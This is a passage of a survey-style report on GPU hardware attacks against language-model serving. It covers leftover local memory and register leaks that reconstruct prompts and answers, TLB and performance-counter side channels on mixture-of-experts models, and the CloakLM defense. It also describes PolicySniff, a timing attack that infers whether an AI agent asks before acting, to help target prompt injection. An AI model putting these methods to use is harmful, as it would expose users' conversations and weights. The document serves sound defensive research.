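# Hardware-specific vulnerabilities in running language models on GPUs, and whether they transfer between chips

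## How a language model runs on a GPU, and what an attacker can share with it

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that does thousands of small calculations at once. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, but the same design suits multiplying large matrices, which is most of the work of running a language model. Research on the security of language models mostly concerns their training and prompts, but the chip a model runs on can also make it vulnerable. After a program ends, its user's data can remain in GPU memory, where the next program may read it. Timing, power use and heat can reveal what a neighbouring program is doing. Heavy use of one part of memory can flip bits in another. Two chips can also round the same sum differently, and an attacker who knows the difference can exploit it.

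How much these vulnerabilities matter to a user depends on which chip runs the model and who else can run programs on it.

### One request, from prompt to answer

Before any request arrives, the serving software copies the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, into the GPU's memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB. The weights stay there while the service runs, and all requests to that GPU use the same copy. If someone alters a weight, every later user gets answers from the altered model until an operator reloads the original weights.

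The software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The GPU then processes all the tokens in parallel, a phase called prefill. According to *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025), the GPU looks up a vector for each token and then stores two more sets of numbers, the keys and values, for each token in every layer of the model. The keys and values form the key-value cache, which lets the model generate each new token without reprocessing the whole text.

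During decoding, the next stage, the model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step, every layer compares the new token's query, another set of numbers, with every cached key. It then adds up the cached values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. Each layer also adds one new key and value to the cache (*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, 2026). The cache grows quickly. In an invented but ordinary model, each of 32 layers might store 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value. At two bytes per number, each token adds about 131 KB, and a conversation of 32,000 tokens fills about 4.2 GB. All of this data derives from what the user and the model wrote, so *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware-protected computing, lists the cache beside the conversation history among the things that need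 protection.

Prefill reuses each weight for many tokens, so its speed is limited by arithmetic. Decoding is limited by memory bandwidth. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the GPU loads the weights, uses them once for a single token and must load them again for the next, while its arithmetic units sit idle. Google Cloud's *accelerator optimized machines*, a catalogue of GPUs for rent, lists a bandwidth of 300 GB per second for NVIDIA's small L4 and 3,350 GB per second for its larger H100. Reading 16 GB of weights takes about 53 milliseconds on the L4 and 5 on the H100, so the L4 cannot produce more than about 19 tokens per second for a single user. An observer who can detect when a GPU is busy with memory and when with arithmetic could in principle tell whether it is processing a prompt or generating an answer.

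Serving software usually runs several requests through the model together in a batch, and it allocates cache memory in fixed-size blocks. When memory runs short, it interrupts a request, frees that request's blocks for others, and later recomputes or reloads what it discarded. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes this arrangement and notes that one long prompt slows every request in the same step. One GPU's memory therefore holds several customers' conversations at once, even when a single company rents the whole GPU. However, most hardware attacks require the attacker to run their own program on the GPU, and these customers can only send text.

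### The parts that matter for security

A program that runs on the GPU, such as one matrix multiplication in a model, is called a GPU kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's chips divide up the work. The smallest unit of execution is a thread. Thirty-two threads form a warp and execute the same instruction in lockstep. Several warps form a block, and each block runs on one streaming multiprocessor, which is a cluster of cores. A large GPU has dozens of streaming multiprocessors.

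The threads of a block share a small, fast local memory, which NVIDIA calls shared memory. A kernel that multiplies matrices copies pieces of them there because main GPU memory is slower to access. When the kernel ends, another kernel may use the same local memory. Some GPUs did not clear it in between, which caused LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in 2024.

Each multiprocessor has its own L1 cache, and all of them share a larger L2 cache. For the RTX 3090, a gaming card, Lin and colleagues cite read delays of about 20 nanoseconds from L1, 100 from L2 and 300 from memory. A program can measure these differences. If its data has dropped out of L2 since its last read, another program has probably been using the cache.

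When data isn't in the caches, the GPU reads it from the memory chips. Consumer cards, workstation cards and some servers use GDDR, while the largest data-center GPUs use HBM, which stacks memory in layers. Both kinds store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and the rows are grouped into banks. To read anything, the memory opens a whole row, which holds 1 to 2 KB in the GDDR6 that Lin and colleagues studied. The charge leaks, so the hardware must refresh every row many times a second. A Rowhammer attack opens one row rapidly and repeatedly to flip bits in the rows next to it.

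Programs use virtual memory addresses, which the GPU translates into physical ones using page tables. It keeps recent translations in a cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). The driver, privileged software that connects the operating system to the GPU, sets up the page tables and allocates memory. A program can reach only the memory listed in its page tables, which keeps users from reaching each other's memory. But the tables are stored as ordinary data in the GPU's memory, so anyone who changes an entry may gain access to another user's memory. A separate piece of hardware, the IOMMU, limits which parts of the computer's main memory the GPU can reach.

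Finally, a general-purpose link called PCIe connects the GPU to the rest of the computer. NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link, connects GPUs to each other, so a model too large for one GPU can run across several. In the largest systems that Google rents out, one NVLink network connects 72 GPUs across 18 instances (rented machines, physical or virtual).

### Ways of sharing a GPU

The simplest arrangement is for programs not to share a GPU. Kubernetes is the standard software for distributing programs over a cluster, and NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says that an ordinary request there gives a program exclusive access to a GPU. Cloud companies do much the same with virtual machines, which are simulated computers that let several customers use one physical server. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, passes the GPUs in its G7e product straight through to the customer's virtual machine, according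 to *Amazon EC2 G7e instances*.

Under time-slicing, by contrast, several programs take turns on one GPU. The companies that offer it disagree about how well it separates them. NVIDIA states that time-slicing in Kubernetes, unlike its partitioning feature, provides no memory or fault isolation. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* also says that it provides no memory or compute isolation. But Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*, which covers Google's own Kubernetes service, claims that software isolates address spaces, performance and errors. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as memory isolation. Google means that programs have separate page tables and so cannot simply read each other's memory, but one program can still use up all the memory. On faults, the claims of Google and NVIDIA contradict each other. Google's advice is stricter than its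 description. Google Cloud's *Share GPUs across workloads with GPU time-sharing*, which allows up to 48 containers (packaged programs) on one GPU, tells customers to share only among workloads "in the same trust boundary".

Time-slicing between virtual machines is a different product with the same name. Each virtual machine gets a virtual GPU with a fixed portion of memory, which stays reserved for as long as that virtual GPU exists. NVIDIA claims strong hardware isolation of memory and faults, but the machines still take turns on the same multiprocessors.

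Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits a GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own multiprocessors and memory. NVIDIA says each partition also has separate paths through the L2 cache, memory controllers and memory buses, so a program in one partition should not be able to slow down a program in another or access its data. However, researchers have since found parts of the GPU that MIG leaves shared. Operators can also let several programs take turns within one partition, but those programs are less strongly separated than programs in different partitions. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs several programs on one GPU at the same time, but Google recommends it for cooperating parts of a single application, where unrelated users would not be sharing the GPU.

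Customers with separate GPUs may still share a server. They do not share GPU cores or GPU memory, but they may share PCIe switches, power supplies and cooling. Google Cloud sets up isolated PCIe paths on its G4 machines so that GPUs assigned to different customers' virtual machines cannot communicate.

In phones and many laptops, the CPU and GPU share a chip and main memory. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used the GPU of an ARM chip to flip bits in the CPU's memory. Any app on such a device may share the chip and memory with a model running there. NVIDIA's GB200, a data-center product, also pairs CPUs with GPUs, but they are separate chips connected by a fast link, and the GPUs have their own HBM.

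### Who meets strangers' code

A GPU processes an online chatbot user's requests in the same batch as strangers' requests, but it does not run strangers' programs unless the company behind the chatbot rents only part of the GPU. A company that rents whole GPUs does not share them with other customers' programs either, at least during the rental.

Cloud customers who rent a fraction of a GPU may share it with strangers. Google lets several virtual machines share one RTX PRO 6000, giving each an eighth, a quarter or half of the card, and claims that this keeps customers securely apart. MIG can split this card into at most four partitions, so eight customers sharing one card must take turns on at least part of it. AWS introduced its first partitioned GPUs in July 2025, with shares as small as an eighth of an L4 and 3 GB of memory (*Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances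 with fractional GPUs*, 2025). The L4 does not support MIG, so virtual machines presumably share it by time-slicing.

These shares suit small models. The largest share Google rents has 48 GB of memory, which 24 billion weights at two bytes each would fill, leaving no room for the cache. For models above 70 billion weights, Google recommends GPUs with 141 GB or more, which it rents only whole. The biggest commercial models are therefore the least likely to share a chip with another customer's program.

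Kubernetes clusters are harder to judge. A cluster on Google's service belongs to one customer, and strangers can run code on it only if that customer lets them, for instance by selling notebooks or small inference jobs to the public. Lin and colleagues base their attack on this kind of time-sliced sharing in the cloud. Such sharing does happen, but it requires an operator who ignores Google's advice about trust boundaries, so the setting is much narrower than the cloud as a whole. University and company servers, where many people have accounts on the same machine, probably fit the attack's assumptions better.

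### What the attacker can do there, and to what end

Research in this field mainly considers a co-resident attacker, who can run ordinary, unprivileged programs on the same machine or GPU as the victim without stealing a password. On a time-sliced GPU, the attacker can look for leftover data, measure cache timing and hammer the memory chips. An attacker inside a MIG partition can reach only the hardware that the partitions still share. An attacker on a neighbouring GPU can reach little beyond the links and the power supply.

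*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not involve a second customer. An unprivileged program on a machine with a single owner changes the GPU's page tables and from there tries to gain full control of the computer. Renting a whole GPU does not prevent this attack, because the hostile program may be one that the owner installed or a service that someone else has broken into.

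The cloud operator is in a stronger position than any of these attackers. Forough and colleagues point out that a provider who controls the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can read unencrypted weights and conversations without exploiting a hardware flaw. The usual defense is confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a program's data from the operator. NVIDIA's H100 extends this protection to GPU memory.

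Attackers in all these positions want to read data, change data, or stop the service. The data they may want to read includes prompts, answers, the key-value cache, and weights that were expensive to produce. A side channel, which is an unintended signal such as timing, can also reveal data, though often only part of it. *GPUHammer* changes data. It flipped a single bit in a weight and cut a model's accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, depending on the network, but all five networks were image classifiers rather than language models. The later work by Lin and colleagues shows how to stop the service. It caused memory errors that the GPU could detect but not repair, after which the GPU aborted every running kernel and needed a reset. They report that recovery on cloud systems takes up to 20 minutes.

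An attacker may change a page table in order to read memory, so a flaw that only corrupts memory can lead to the theft of a whole model.

### What "architecture" and "transfer" mean

Security papers often report that an attack works on a certain "architecture", but the word has several meanings. It can refer to the vendor (NVIDIA, AMD, Apple) or to a vendor's design generation, such as Ampere or Hopper. It can also mean the die, the piece of silicon itself, such as the GA102 used in both the RTX 3090 gaming card and the A6000 workstation card. Some authors mean the type of memory, and others mean the software library that chooses which kernel performs a multiplication. Updating that library can change the order of additions even if the chip stays the same. From here on, this report uses "architecture" to mean a vendor's design generation.

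A GPU's generation alone is less informative than one might expect, as a few NVIDIA products from Google's catalogue and from Lin and colleagues' work show.

| GPU | Generation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | HBM2 or HBM2e |
| A6000 | Ampere | GDDR6 |
| L4 | Ada Lovelace | GDDR6 |
| H100 | Hopper | HBM3 |
| B200 | Blackwell | HBM3e |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Blackwell | GDDR7 |

An attack on GDDR6 chips might carry over from the A6000 to the L4, which is a different generation, but fail on the A100, which is the same generation as the A6000. Even GPUs with the same generation, die and type of memory can differ in how easily their bits flip. In *GPUThor*, the A5000 and the A6000, which match in all three, differed more than threefold in bit flips per gigabyte.

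"Transfer" is also used loosely, to mean that an attack on one chip works on another. In the strictest sense, the attack works without any changes. For example, a student might write a program that recovers leftover data on an Ampere card, then copy the file to a Hopper card and recover data there too. Owners of that Hopper card would then be at immediate risk.

An attack may also transfer after adaptation. For example, a timing attack tuned to the size of one GPU's L2 cache might produce only noise on a newer GPU with a larger cache, until the attacker spends two weeks measuring the new cache and adjusting the program. The newer GPU is still vulnerable, but exploiting it takes skill and time.

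In the loosest sense of transfer, only the kind of flaw recurs. For example, one vendor might fail to clear local memory between programs, while another, on an unrelated chip, fails to clear registers, the tiny stores that hold the numbers a thread is working on. The two attacks would share no code, and the first vendor's patch would not protect the second vendor's customers. Claims of this kind of transfer are also the hardest to refute. If an attack program fails on a new chip, that is evidence against unchanged transfer, but it is little evidence about what a patient attacker could adapt and almost no evidence about whether the new chip has a similar flaw of its own.

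## Data left behind in GPU memory

When a program on an ordinary processor asks for memory, the operating system provides memory that reads as zeros, so the program cannot see what was stored there before. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) explains that GPUs managed their own memory and gave no such guarantee. A finished program's data could stay in place, where another program could read it, until it was overwritten.

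Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani described an indirect leak on NVIDIA GPUs in *CUDA Leaks* (2013). When a kernel has more variables than its registers can hold, it keeps the rest in main GPU memory, in space that could overlap with memory reserved for another program. In one example, the researchers obtained 64 KB of leaked data from two runs. In *Stealing Webpages Rendered on Your Browser by Exploiting GPU Vulnerabilities* (2014), Lee, Kim and colleagues found that neither NVIDIA's nor AMD's GPUs cleared main memory before giving it to a new program.

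A language model's weights and key-value cache are in main GPU memory, so a leak there could expose whole conversations. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* reports that many flaws behind such leaks now have patches. Two leaks that researchers later demonstrated on language models came from local memory and registers, which are much smaller.

### How LeftoverLocals works

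Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) showed in *LeftoverLocals* that a program could read what another program had left in a GPU's local memory. On the GPUs they describe, kernels from different programs take turns, and each kernel has the whole GPU to itself while it runs.

The victim's kernel copies data into local memory and finishes its calculation. On an affected GPU, nothing then clears that memory. The attacker's kernel runs next, receives the same local memory, and copies its contents to main GPU memory that the attacker's program can read. Any attacker who shares the GPU and can run programs on it can do this, and Sorensen and Khlaaf wrote attack kernels of fewer than ten lines. GPUs do not log such reads, so a victim has little chance of noticing them.

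The size of the leak depends on how much local memory the GPU has. Sorensen and Khlaaf mainly used the Radeon RX 7900 XT, an AMD graphics card with 84 compute units, AMD's counterpart to streaming multiprocessors. Each unit has 64 KB (65,536 bytes) of local memory, so the card has about 5.5 MB in total, which matches the amount they report for each run of the attacker's kernel.

They also report about 181 MB per query for a model with 7 billion weights. Dividing 181 MB by 5.5 MB gives about 33, the number of layers they count in the model. The 181 MB figure therefore assumes that the attacker's code runs after every layer, and it looks like a calculated maximum rather than a measured total. "Query" seems to mean a single pass through the model, which produces one token. An answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 passes and could in principle leak about 36 GB, though much of that would be the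 same weights repeated.

### From fragments to an answer

About half of the data leaked from each layer is weights, and the other half is the layer's inputs. The attacker gets only part of each, since a layer's weights and inputs can total hundreds of megabytes. They can still recover the response if the victim is using a model that anyone can download.

The attacker first identifies the model by comparing the leaked weights, about 80 MB over 33 layers, with those of published models. Sorensen and Khlaaf assumed that this would be easy and did not measure how reliably it works. After identifying the model, the attacker can download it instead of stealing the rest of the weights.

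The attacker then looks for the input to the model's last layer. This input is a list of numbers, *h*, in which the earlier layers have condensed everything they computed from the conversation. The last layer multiplies *h* by a large table of weights, *W*, to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = *W* × *h*

Suppose *h* is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has only three tokens, whose rows in *W* are (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no" and (−1, 1) for "maybe". The scores are 2, 1 and −1, so the model's next token is "yes". Anyone who has *W* and learns *h* can compute these scores without running the earlier layers.

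*LeftoverLocals*, a later talk under the same title (Sorensen, 2024), gave the real dimensions. *W* has 32,001 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 131 million in all, which is far too many for local memory. But *h* has only 4,096 numbers, which take up 16 KB at four bytes each and fit in the local memory of a single compute unit. A well-optimized kernel keeps *h* there because it needs the same numbers for every row of *W*. The attacker reads *h* after each pass, computes the scores, and recovers the answer token by token. If the serving software picks at random among the high-scoring tokens, the attacker can use the scores only to narrow down which token it picked.

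The reconstructed text can contain several kinds of error. If the attacker's kernel runs twice before the model moves to the next token, the same token appears twice. If it runs too late, another kernel has overwritten *h* and a token is missing. Sometimes the attacker mistakes other data for *h* and gets a meaningless token, or *h* is slightly damaged and gives a token with a related meaning. In the published example, the attacker's copy wrongly contained "Facebook" in a text that named companies such as Google and Amazon. Sorensen and Khlaaf call the result high fidelity, but they support this with a demonstration rather than an error rate.

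Two conditions also made the demonstrated attack easier. The victim ran llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Its code for this multiplication kept partial sums in local memory instead of *h*, so Sorensen and Khlaaf replaced it with a more conventional version. They say that a more complex calculation would work against the original code, but they did not carry it out. The victim was also a single user in a chat session, whereas an attacker on a large service would have to separate the batched requests of many users.

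### Which devices leaked

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested each device by running two programs on it. One repeatedly filled local memory with a known number, such as 123, and the other repeatedly read local memory without writing to it first. If the second program reliably found that number, data had passed between the programs. Sorensen and Khlaaf list 14 devices from seven vendors in their tables, but give the number of devices as 11 in their text.

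| Vendor | Devices tested | What the reading program found |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | The known number |
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (3rd generation), MacBook Air (M2) | The known number |
| Qualcomm | Phones with Snapdragon 835 and Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 chips | The known number |
| Arm | Three devices with Mali GPUs | Other non-zero values |
| Imagination | One phone with a PowerVR GE8320 | Zeros |
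| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | Zeros |
| Intel | One NUC mini-computer | Zeros |

The positive results are convincing because a program is very unlikely to find the chosen number throughout local memory by chance. The negative results are weaker. The one phone with an Imagination GPU returned only zeros, but Google later observed the leak on other Imagination GPUs, making Imagination the fourth affected vendor. NVIDIA's result also comes from a single card, though NVIDIA told the researchers that its devices were not affected. On the Arm devices, local memory contained nonzero data. Arm's staff reviewed the data and concluded that it did not come from another program, but the researchers had no independent confirmation.

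AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, a security bulletin last revised in July 2025, lists many more products than the researchers did and matters more for large language models. It includes the Instinct MI300X, a data-center GPU, and the newer Radeon RX 9000 cards. The bulletin gives AMD's account of which products need updates and contains no new tests. When Sorensen and Khlaaf retested on January 10, 2024, the iPad no longer seemed to leak, but the MacBook Air still did. The iPad's chip had not changed, so a software update was apparently enough to stop its leak.

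They also observed the leak between users of the same Linux server and between containers. They thought large clouds were less exposed, partly because NVIDIA's and AMD's virtual GPUs physically divide the chip. Partitioning does this, but virtual machines that share an NVIDIA GPU by time-slicing rely on memory being cleared. AMD's bulletin also lists fixes for leaks between virtual machines on the MI210 and MI300X, which suggests that virtualization alone did not protect customers on those cards.

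### Why unrelated chips had the same flaw

A gap in the programming standards is a more likely explanation for the shared flaw than a copied mistake, because AMD, Apple and Qualcomm design their GPUs separately. Programmers cannot count on local memory keeping its contents from one kernel to the next, but the standards did not clearly require the GPU to erase them either. A kernel that reads local memory before writing to it has "undefined behavior", so the read may return anything, including someone else's data.

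Erasing memory takes time, and vendors built GPUs for graphics, where speed was critical. Security flaws in graphics had seldom had serious consequences, according to Sorensen and Khlaaf. They knew of no common security specification for GPUs and no portable test for simple leaks. However, the specification of Vulkan, a standard programming interface for GPUs, forbids implementations from breaking the operating system's guarantees about which processes can see each other's memory. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the original announcement, quotes this rule, which several of the tested platforms broke.

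NVIDIA's different result may be due more to a past fix than to chip design. Earlier research had shown leaks from NVIDIA's local memory, and *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) reports that server, consumer and mobile GPUs were all vulnerable. Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that NVIDIA fixed the problem because of that research.

The researchers needed four programs to test so many devices: one for Vulkan, one for OpenCL (another standard interface), an app for Apple's Metal interface, and an app for Android. All four shared the same idea, and the Android app used the same kernels as the Vulkan program, but the surrounding software and the amount of local memory to read differed. The researchers used trial and error to stop compilers from deleting the suspicious reads. The RX 7900 XT leaked through both Vulkan and OpenCL, so the cause was probably beneath both interfaces.

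On phones, the researchers could not read local memory from an app in the background. The attack worked only when the two apps ran side by side or someone switched quickly between them. It failed in web browsers because WebGPU, the interface that gives web pages access to the GPU, sets local memory to zero before a page's program can read it. A test page read only zeros, even on devices that leaked through other interfaces.

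The simple test therefore transferred between vendors with modest adaptation. Adapting the full attack on a language model would take more work, because the pattern used to find *h* in the leaked data probably changes with the model and the GPU. Sorensen and Khlaaf describe that attack in detail only for the RX 7900 XT.

### Leftover registers

In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) found a similar flaw in registers. All four chips they tested leaked: Apple's M1 and A11, Qualcomm's Adreno 618 and NVIDIA's RTX 2070. NVIDIA's clean result in the LeftoverLocals tests therefore applies only to local memory on one newer card.

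The leak differed by vendor. On the Apple and Qualcomm chips, registers kept their values after a kernel ended, including intermediate results that the kernel never saved. On Qualcomm's chip, a leftover value stayed in the register with the same number, so an attacker could choose which value to read. Apple's chips reassigned registers in no pattern the researchers could find. On NVIDIA's card, only values that the victim's kernel had written to memory leaked, and only those from half of each 32-thread warp. This still exposed much of a neural network's work, because in PyTorch and tinygrad, two common software frameworks, each layer ran as a separate kernel and had to write its output to memory for the next one.

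Pustelnik and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the NVIDIA card. GPT-2 first turns each token into 768 numbers, which depend only on the token and its position in the text. With 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are about 51 million possible sets of numbers. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute these sets in advance and search them for the leaked numbers. Matching 16 consecutive numbers was enough to identify a token.

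This attack can recover both prompts and answers, because both go through this first step. The researchers report recovering every token correctly, at 22.5 seconds per token on a desktop computer. Building a lookup table for the first 30 positions took 8 minutes, and a long conversation would need a much larger table. They argue that the method would also work on the largest models, since all language models start by turning tokens into numbers, but they tested only GPT-2. An attacker would not have the necessary table for a model whose weights are secret.

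Their other neural-network experiments used a small image classifier. On the Qualcomm phone, they recovered up to 44.4% of the classifier's first-layer output after one run. They also measured how fast data left in registers could leak by building a covert channel, a hidden path between two cooperating programs. It carried 413 megabits per second on Apple's hardware, 241 on NVIDIA's and 19 on Qualcomm's. Those rates describe ideal conditions, because the sending program was deliberately leaking data.

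Reading leftover registers takes more skill than the LeftoverLocals attack on local memory, which anyone who can write a GPU kernel could attempt. The compilers on the tested platforms never produced code that read a register before writing to it, so the researchers had to alter compiled GPU programs by hand.

### Clearing the memory

One defense is to overwrite local memory with zeros before anyone else can read it. Programmers can add instructions for this at the end of each kernel, but the compiler may remove them because the kernel never reads the zeros and they don't affect its result. Marking the memory as "volatile" tells the compiler to keep every write. It is difficult to check that the compiler kept the writes, because GPU systems do not usually store the compiled program as a separate file and few tools can analyze one. Most people who run language models also depend on libraries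 that other people wrote, and may not know which kernels use local memory.

It is more practical for the driver or the hardware to clear local memory, but the GPU has to treat a kernel's calculation and the clearing as one step that no other kernel can interrupt. Mesa, an open-source set of graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs when Sorensen and Khlaaf tested them. However, it used a separate kernel that ran after the victim's, and an attacker's kernel could run between the two.

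Even that may not be enough if programs run at the same time. *GPU kernel implementations susceptible to memory leak*, a notice from CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, warns that an attacker can also read data from a kernel that is still running. AMD's fix is a mode that stops processes from running in parallel and clears registers between them. It is off by default, and AMD expects it to slow GPUs that several processes would otherwise use at once.

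Registers need a separate defense. Pustelnik and colleagues say a kernel can protect its data on Apple's and Qualcomm's chips by zeroing its registers before it ends, but this does not work on NVIDIA's, according to them. They suggest that the GPU's firmware, its built-in control software, should clear registers whenever it assigns them to a new kernel. Only the vendor can make that change, because GPUs generally run only firmware the vendor has approved.

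Clearing GPU memory between programs also doesn't remove data left behind when one program reuses its own memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) note in *CloakLM* that PyTorch holds on to GPU memory and may reuse it for different requests or users. The leftover data would reach a chatbot's users only through a bug in the serving software.

### What CloakLM protects

CloakLM is a defense against the theft of secret weights. Jain and colleagues consider an attacker outside the serving software who gets a raw copy of main GPU memory or of the traffic on the PCIe link, perhaps by controlling another machine in the data center or attaching a device to the link. Serving software normally stores weights in long unbroken stretches and in a predictable order, so the attacker can work out where each layer begins.

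CloakLM loads a model's layers in random order and scatters their pages across the GPU's memory. The model's own kernels still reach the right data through the page tables, so the model's answers do not change. CloakLM also sends harmless extra traffic over the PCIe link to slow copying.

The tests used language models from the Llama and Qwen families. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, CloakLM reduced the share of address ranges stored in unbroken stretches from 91% to 2%. Without CloakLM, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. They measured no slowdown in normal operation after the shuffling. Their attack tried different orderings of the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer, so the result mainly shows that this kind of search fails. The weights are still unencrypted,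 and Jain and colleagues accept that attackers may find better methods.

CloakLM explicitly leaves leftover-memory attacks out of scope. No matter how scattered the pages are, a kernel fetches the correct numbers and places them in local memory in the order it needs. A LeftoverLocals attacker can read them there. In the published attack, the attacker already has the weights and wants *h*, which CloakLM does not hide.

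## Timing and contention between programs on a shared GPU

Programs sharing a GPU compete for caches, processing time and links, even when the GPU's memory is cleared. When one program uses a shared resource, the others wait. An attacker can time the delays to their own program and work out what the victim was doing, without reading any of the victim's data.

Suppose an attacker's kernel takes 1 millisecond on an idle GPU and 3 milliseconds when another program is taking turns with it. If six runs take 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 1 milliseconds, the other program was busy during the third, fourth and fifth. To identify what it was doing, attackers usually run likely victim programs themselves beforehand, record the delays each one causes, and train a classifier to recognize them. The classifier can only choose from the programs on the attacker's list, so 90% accuracy is much more impressive with 20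 candidates, where guessing succeeds 5% of the time, than with two.

### Caches and TLBs

An attacker can spy through the L2 cache by filling it with their own data, letting the victim run, and then timing how long it takes to read the data again. Slow reads mean the victim has been using the cache. This works even when the victim runs on another multiprocessor. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) used contention in an A100's L2 cache to pass a prepared message between cooperating programs, and 99.994% of the bits arrived correctly.

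An ordinary language model is harder to follow this way because it reads gigabytes of weights through a cache that holds only megabytes. By the time it finishes a token, the cache mostly contains whatever it used last. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with CPU caches and looked for a hardware structure that covers more memory. On GPUs they chose the TLB, which stores recent address translations. On the NVIDIA A6000 they tested, each entry in the last-level TLB covers 32 MB, and the whole TLB covers about 2 GB.

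The translation lookaside buffer (TLB) shows which regions of memory a program has used recently. This reveals little about a model that uses all its weights for every token, but it could reveal more about the many recent models that use only some of their weights for each token.

### How a model's choice of experts reveals its text

A mixture-of-experts model has many small sub-networks, called experts, in each layer and sends each token to only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the main model in *MoEcho*, each of 26 layers has 64 experts. A router scores every expert for the current token and picks the six highest-scoring ones. Running only six experts saves a lot of computation, but which six run depends on the text.

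The attacker can observe different things in the two phases of a request. During prefill, the software groups the prompt's tokens by expert, so the attacker sees only how many tokens each expert received. For example, if three tokens in a toy layer with four experts go to experts 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 2, the attacker sees loads of 3, 2, 1 and 0. During decoding, the model handles one token at a time, so the attacker can see which experts each token of the answer used.

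Ding and colleagues tested whether these patterns differ with the subject of a prompt. Of the model's 1,664 experts, 353 had significantly different loads between prompts about the common cold and prompts about hemophilia, but only 85 did between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer.

The attacker measured the experts' loads with performance counters, which GPUs provide to help developers find out why a program is slow. Each expert performs one particular small calculation exactly once, and that calculation uses more threads when the expert has more tokens to process. The attacker read these thread counts through Nsight, NVIDIA's profiling tool, without administrator rights. The measured loads had a correlation of 0.993 with the true loads.

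To find out which experts each answer token used, the attacker displaces the TLB's entries, waits for the model to produce a token, and then times an access to each expert's weights. A fast access means the translation is back in the TLB, so the model has probably used that expert. The attack correctly identified 94.3% of the active experts. Many of the errors came from neighboring experts whose weights shared a TLB entry. In one example, the model used experts 60, 62 and 63, and the attacker wrongly added 61.

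The researchers tested the attack on prompts derived from synthetic health records. When short prompts followed a known template, the attacker could use the counters to identify which of 116 illnesses was mentioned, with 99.8% accuracy. For free-form prompts, accuracy was only 56.5% for short prompts and 68.8% for long ones, even with exact loads recorded inside the model, though guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. The TLB attack recovered 82.5% of the tokens in the model's answers, compared with 93.6% when the attacker had a perfect record of the experts. Some of the errors made with the perfect record were harmless, such as "home mouse" for "house mouse", but one changed the year 1999 to 1989.

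Models with few experts leak less. TinyMixtral has only four per layer, and its exact loads revealed the illness in 9.5% of short free-form prompts. Ding and colleagues also inferred facial features from the loads of a model that processes images, but they recorded those loads inside the model instead of measuring them through the GPU.

Administrators can stop the first attack by restricting access to the performance counters. The second requires the attacker to read the same copy of the weights as the victim. Ding and colleagues justify this by assuming that both programs share a model library, but two programs that load the same library normally get separate copies of the weights in GPU memory, with separate page tables. Each token also uses six experts of about 32 MB in each of 26 layers, or about 5 GB in total. This is more than twice what the TLB covers, so the attacker would presumably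 have to check it several times per token.

Other programs also add noise to the signal. With one more copy of the model running, the share of experts that the TLB attack identified fell from 94.3% to 85.1%, and with three more it fell to 68.3%. The attack is hard to notice because it slowed the victim by only 5%. The attack that used the counters slowed it by 7.9%.

The proposed defenses all have drawbacks, although the researchers did not measure how large they are. Restricting the counters takes a useful tool away from honest developers. Adding noise to the router would sometimes send tokens to the wrong experts and make the answers worse. Running the experts in random order adds overhead, and spreading them over several GPUs may move the leak to the links between the GPUs.

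### Taking turns on the processor

Under time-slicing, an attacker can repeatedly run a very short kernel and time each run, without needing counters or the victim's weights. When the victim is also active, the measured time includes the victim's turns. According to Fu and colleagues, an earlier attack called TIMESLICE-SANDWICH used this method to recover the architecture of a neural network with an F1 score of 94.4%. The F1 score measures accuracy, counting both missed cases and false alarms.

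*PolicySniff* used the method to infer whether an AI agent (a language model that can take actions such as deleting files or sending messages) is set to ask the user before consequential actions. An attacker planting malicious instructions in a web page would prefer an agent that does not ask.

The victim was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, running on an A100. The service had already processed the setting and stored it in the key-value cache, so during the measurements the model processed only the task, whose text was the same under both settings. The task's tokens still attended to the cached setting, which changed the model's activations and therefore which experts the router chose. The serving software ran each selected expert separately, so requests that used more distinct experts tended to take longer. In one set of tests, requests finished about 83 milliseconds sooner on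 average when the setting required the agent to ask first.

The attacker first timed the same task under both settings. In the simplest version, the attacker then measured how long the victim stayed busy, averaged two requests, and chose the setting whose earlier time was closer. This was correct in 46 of 48 cases. In a larger study of 120 scenarios, each with five levels of authorization, accuracy was 94.2% for actions that nobody had approved and 91.1% over all 1,200 decisions, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was still 88.8% on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both settings, so the timing revealed information that the agent's decision did not.

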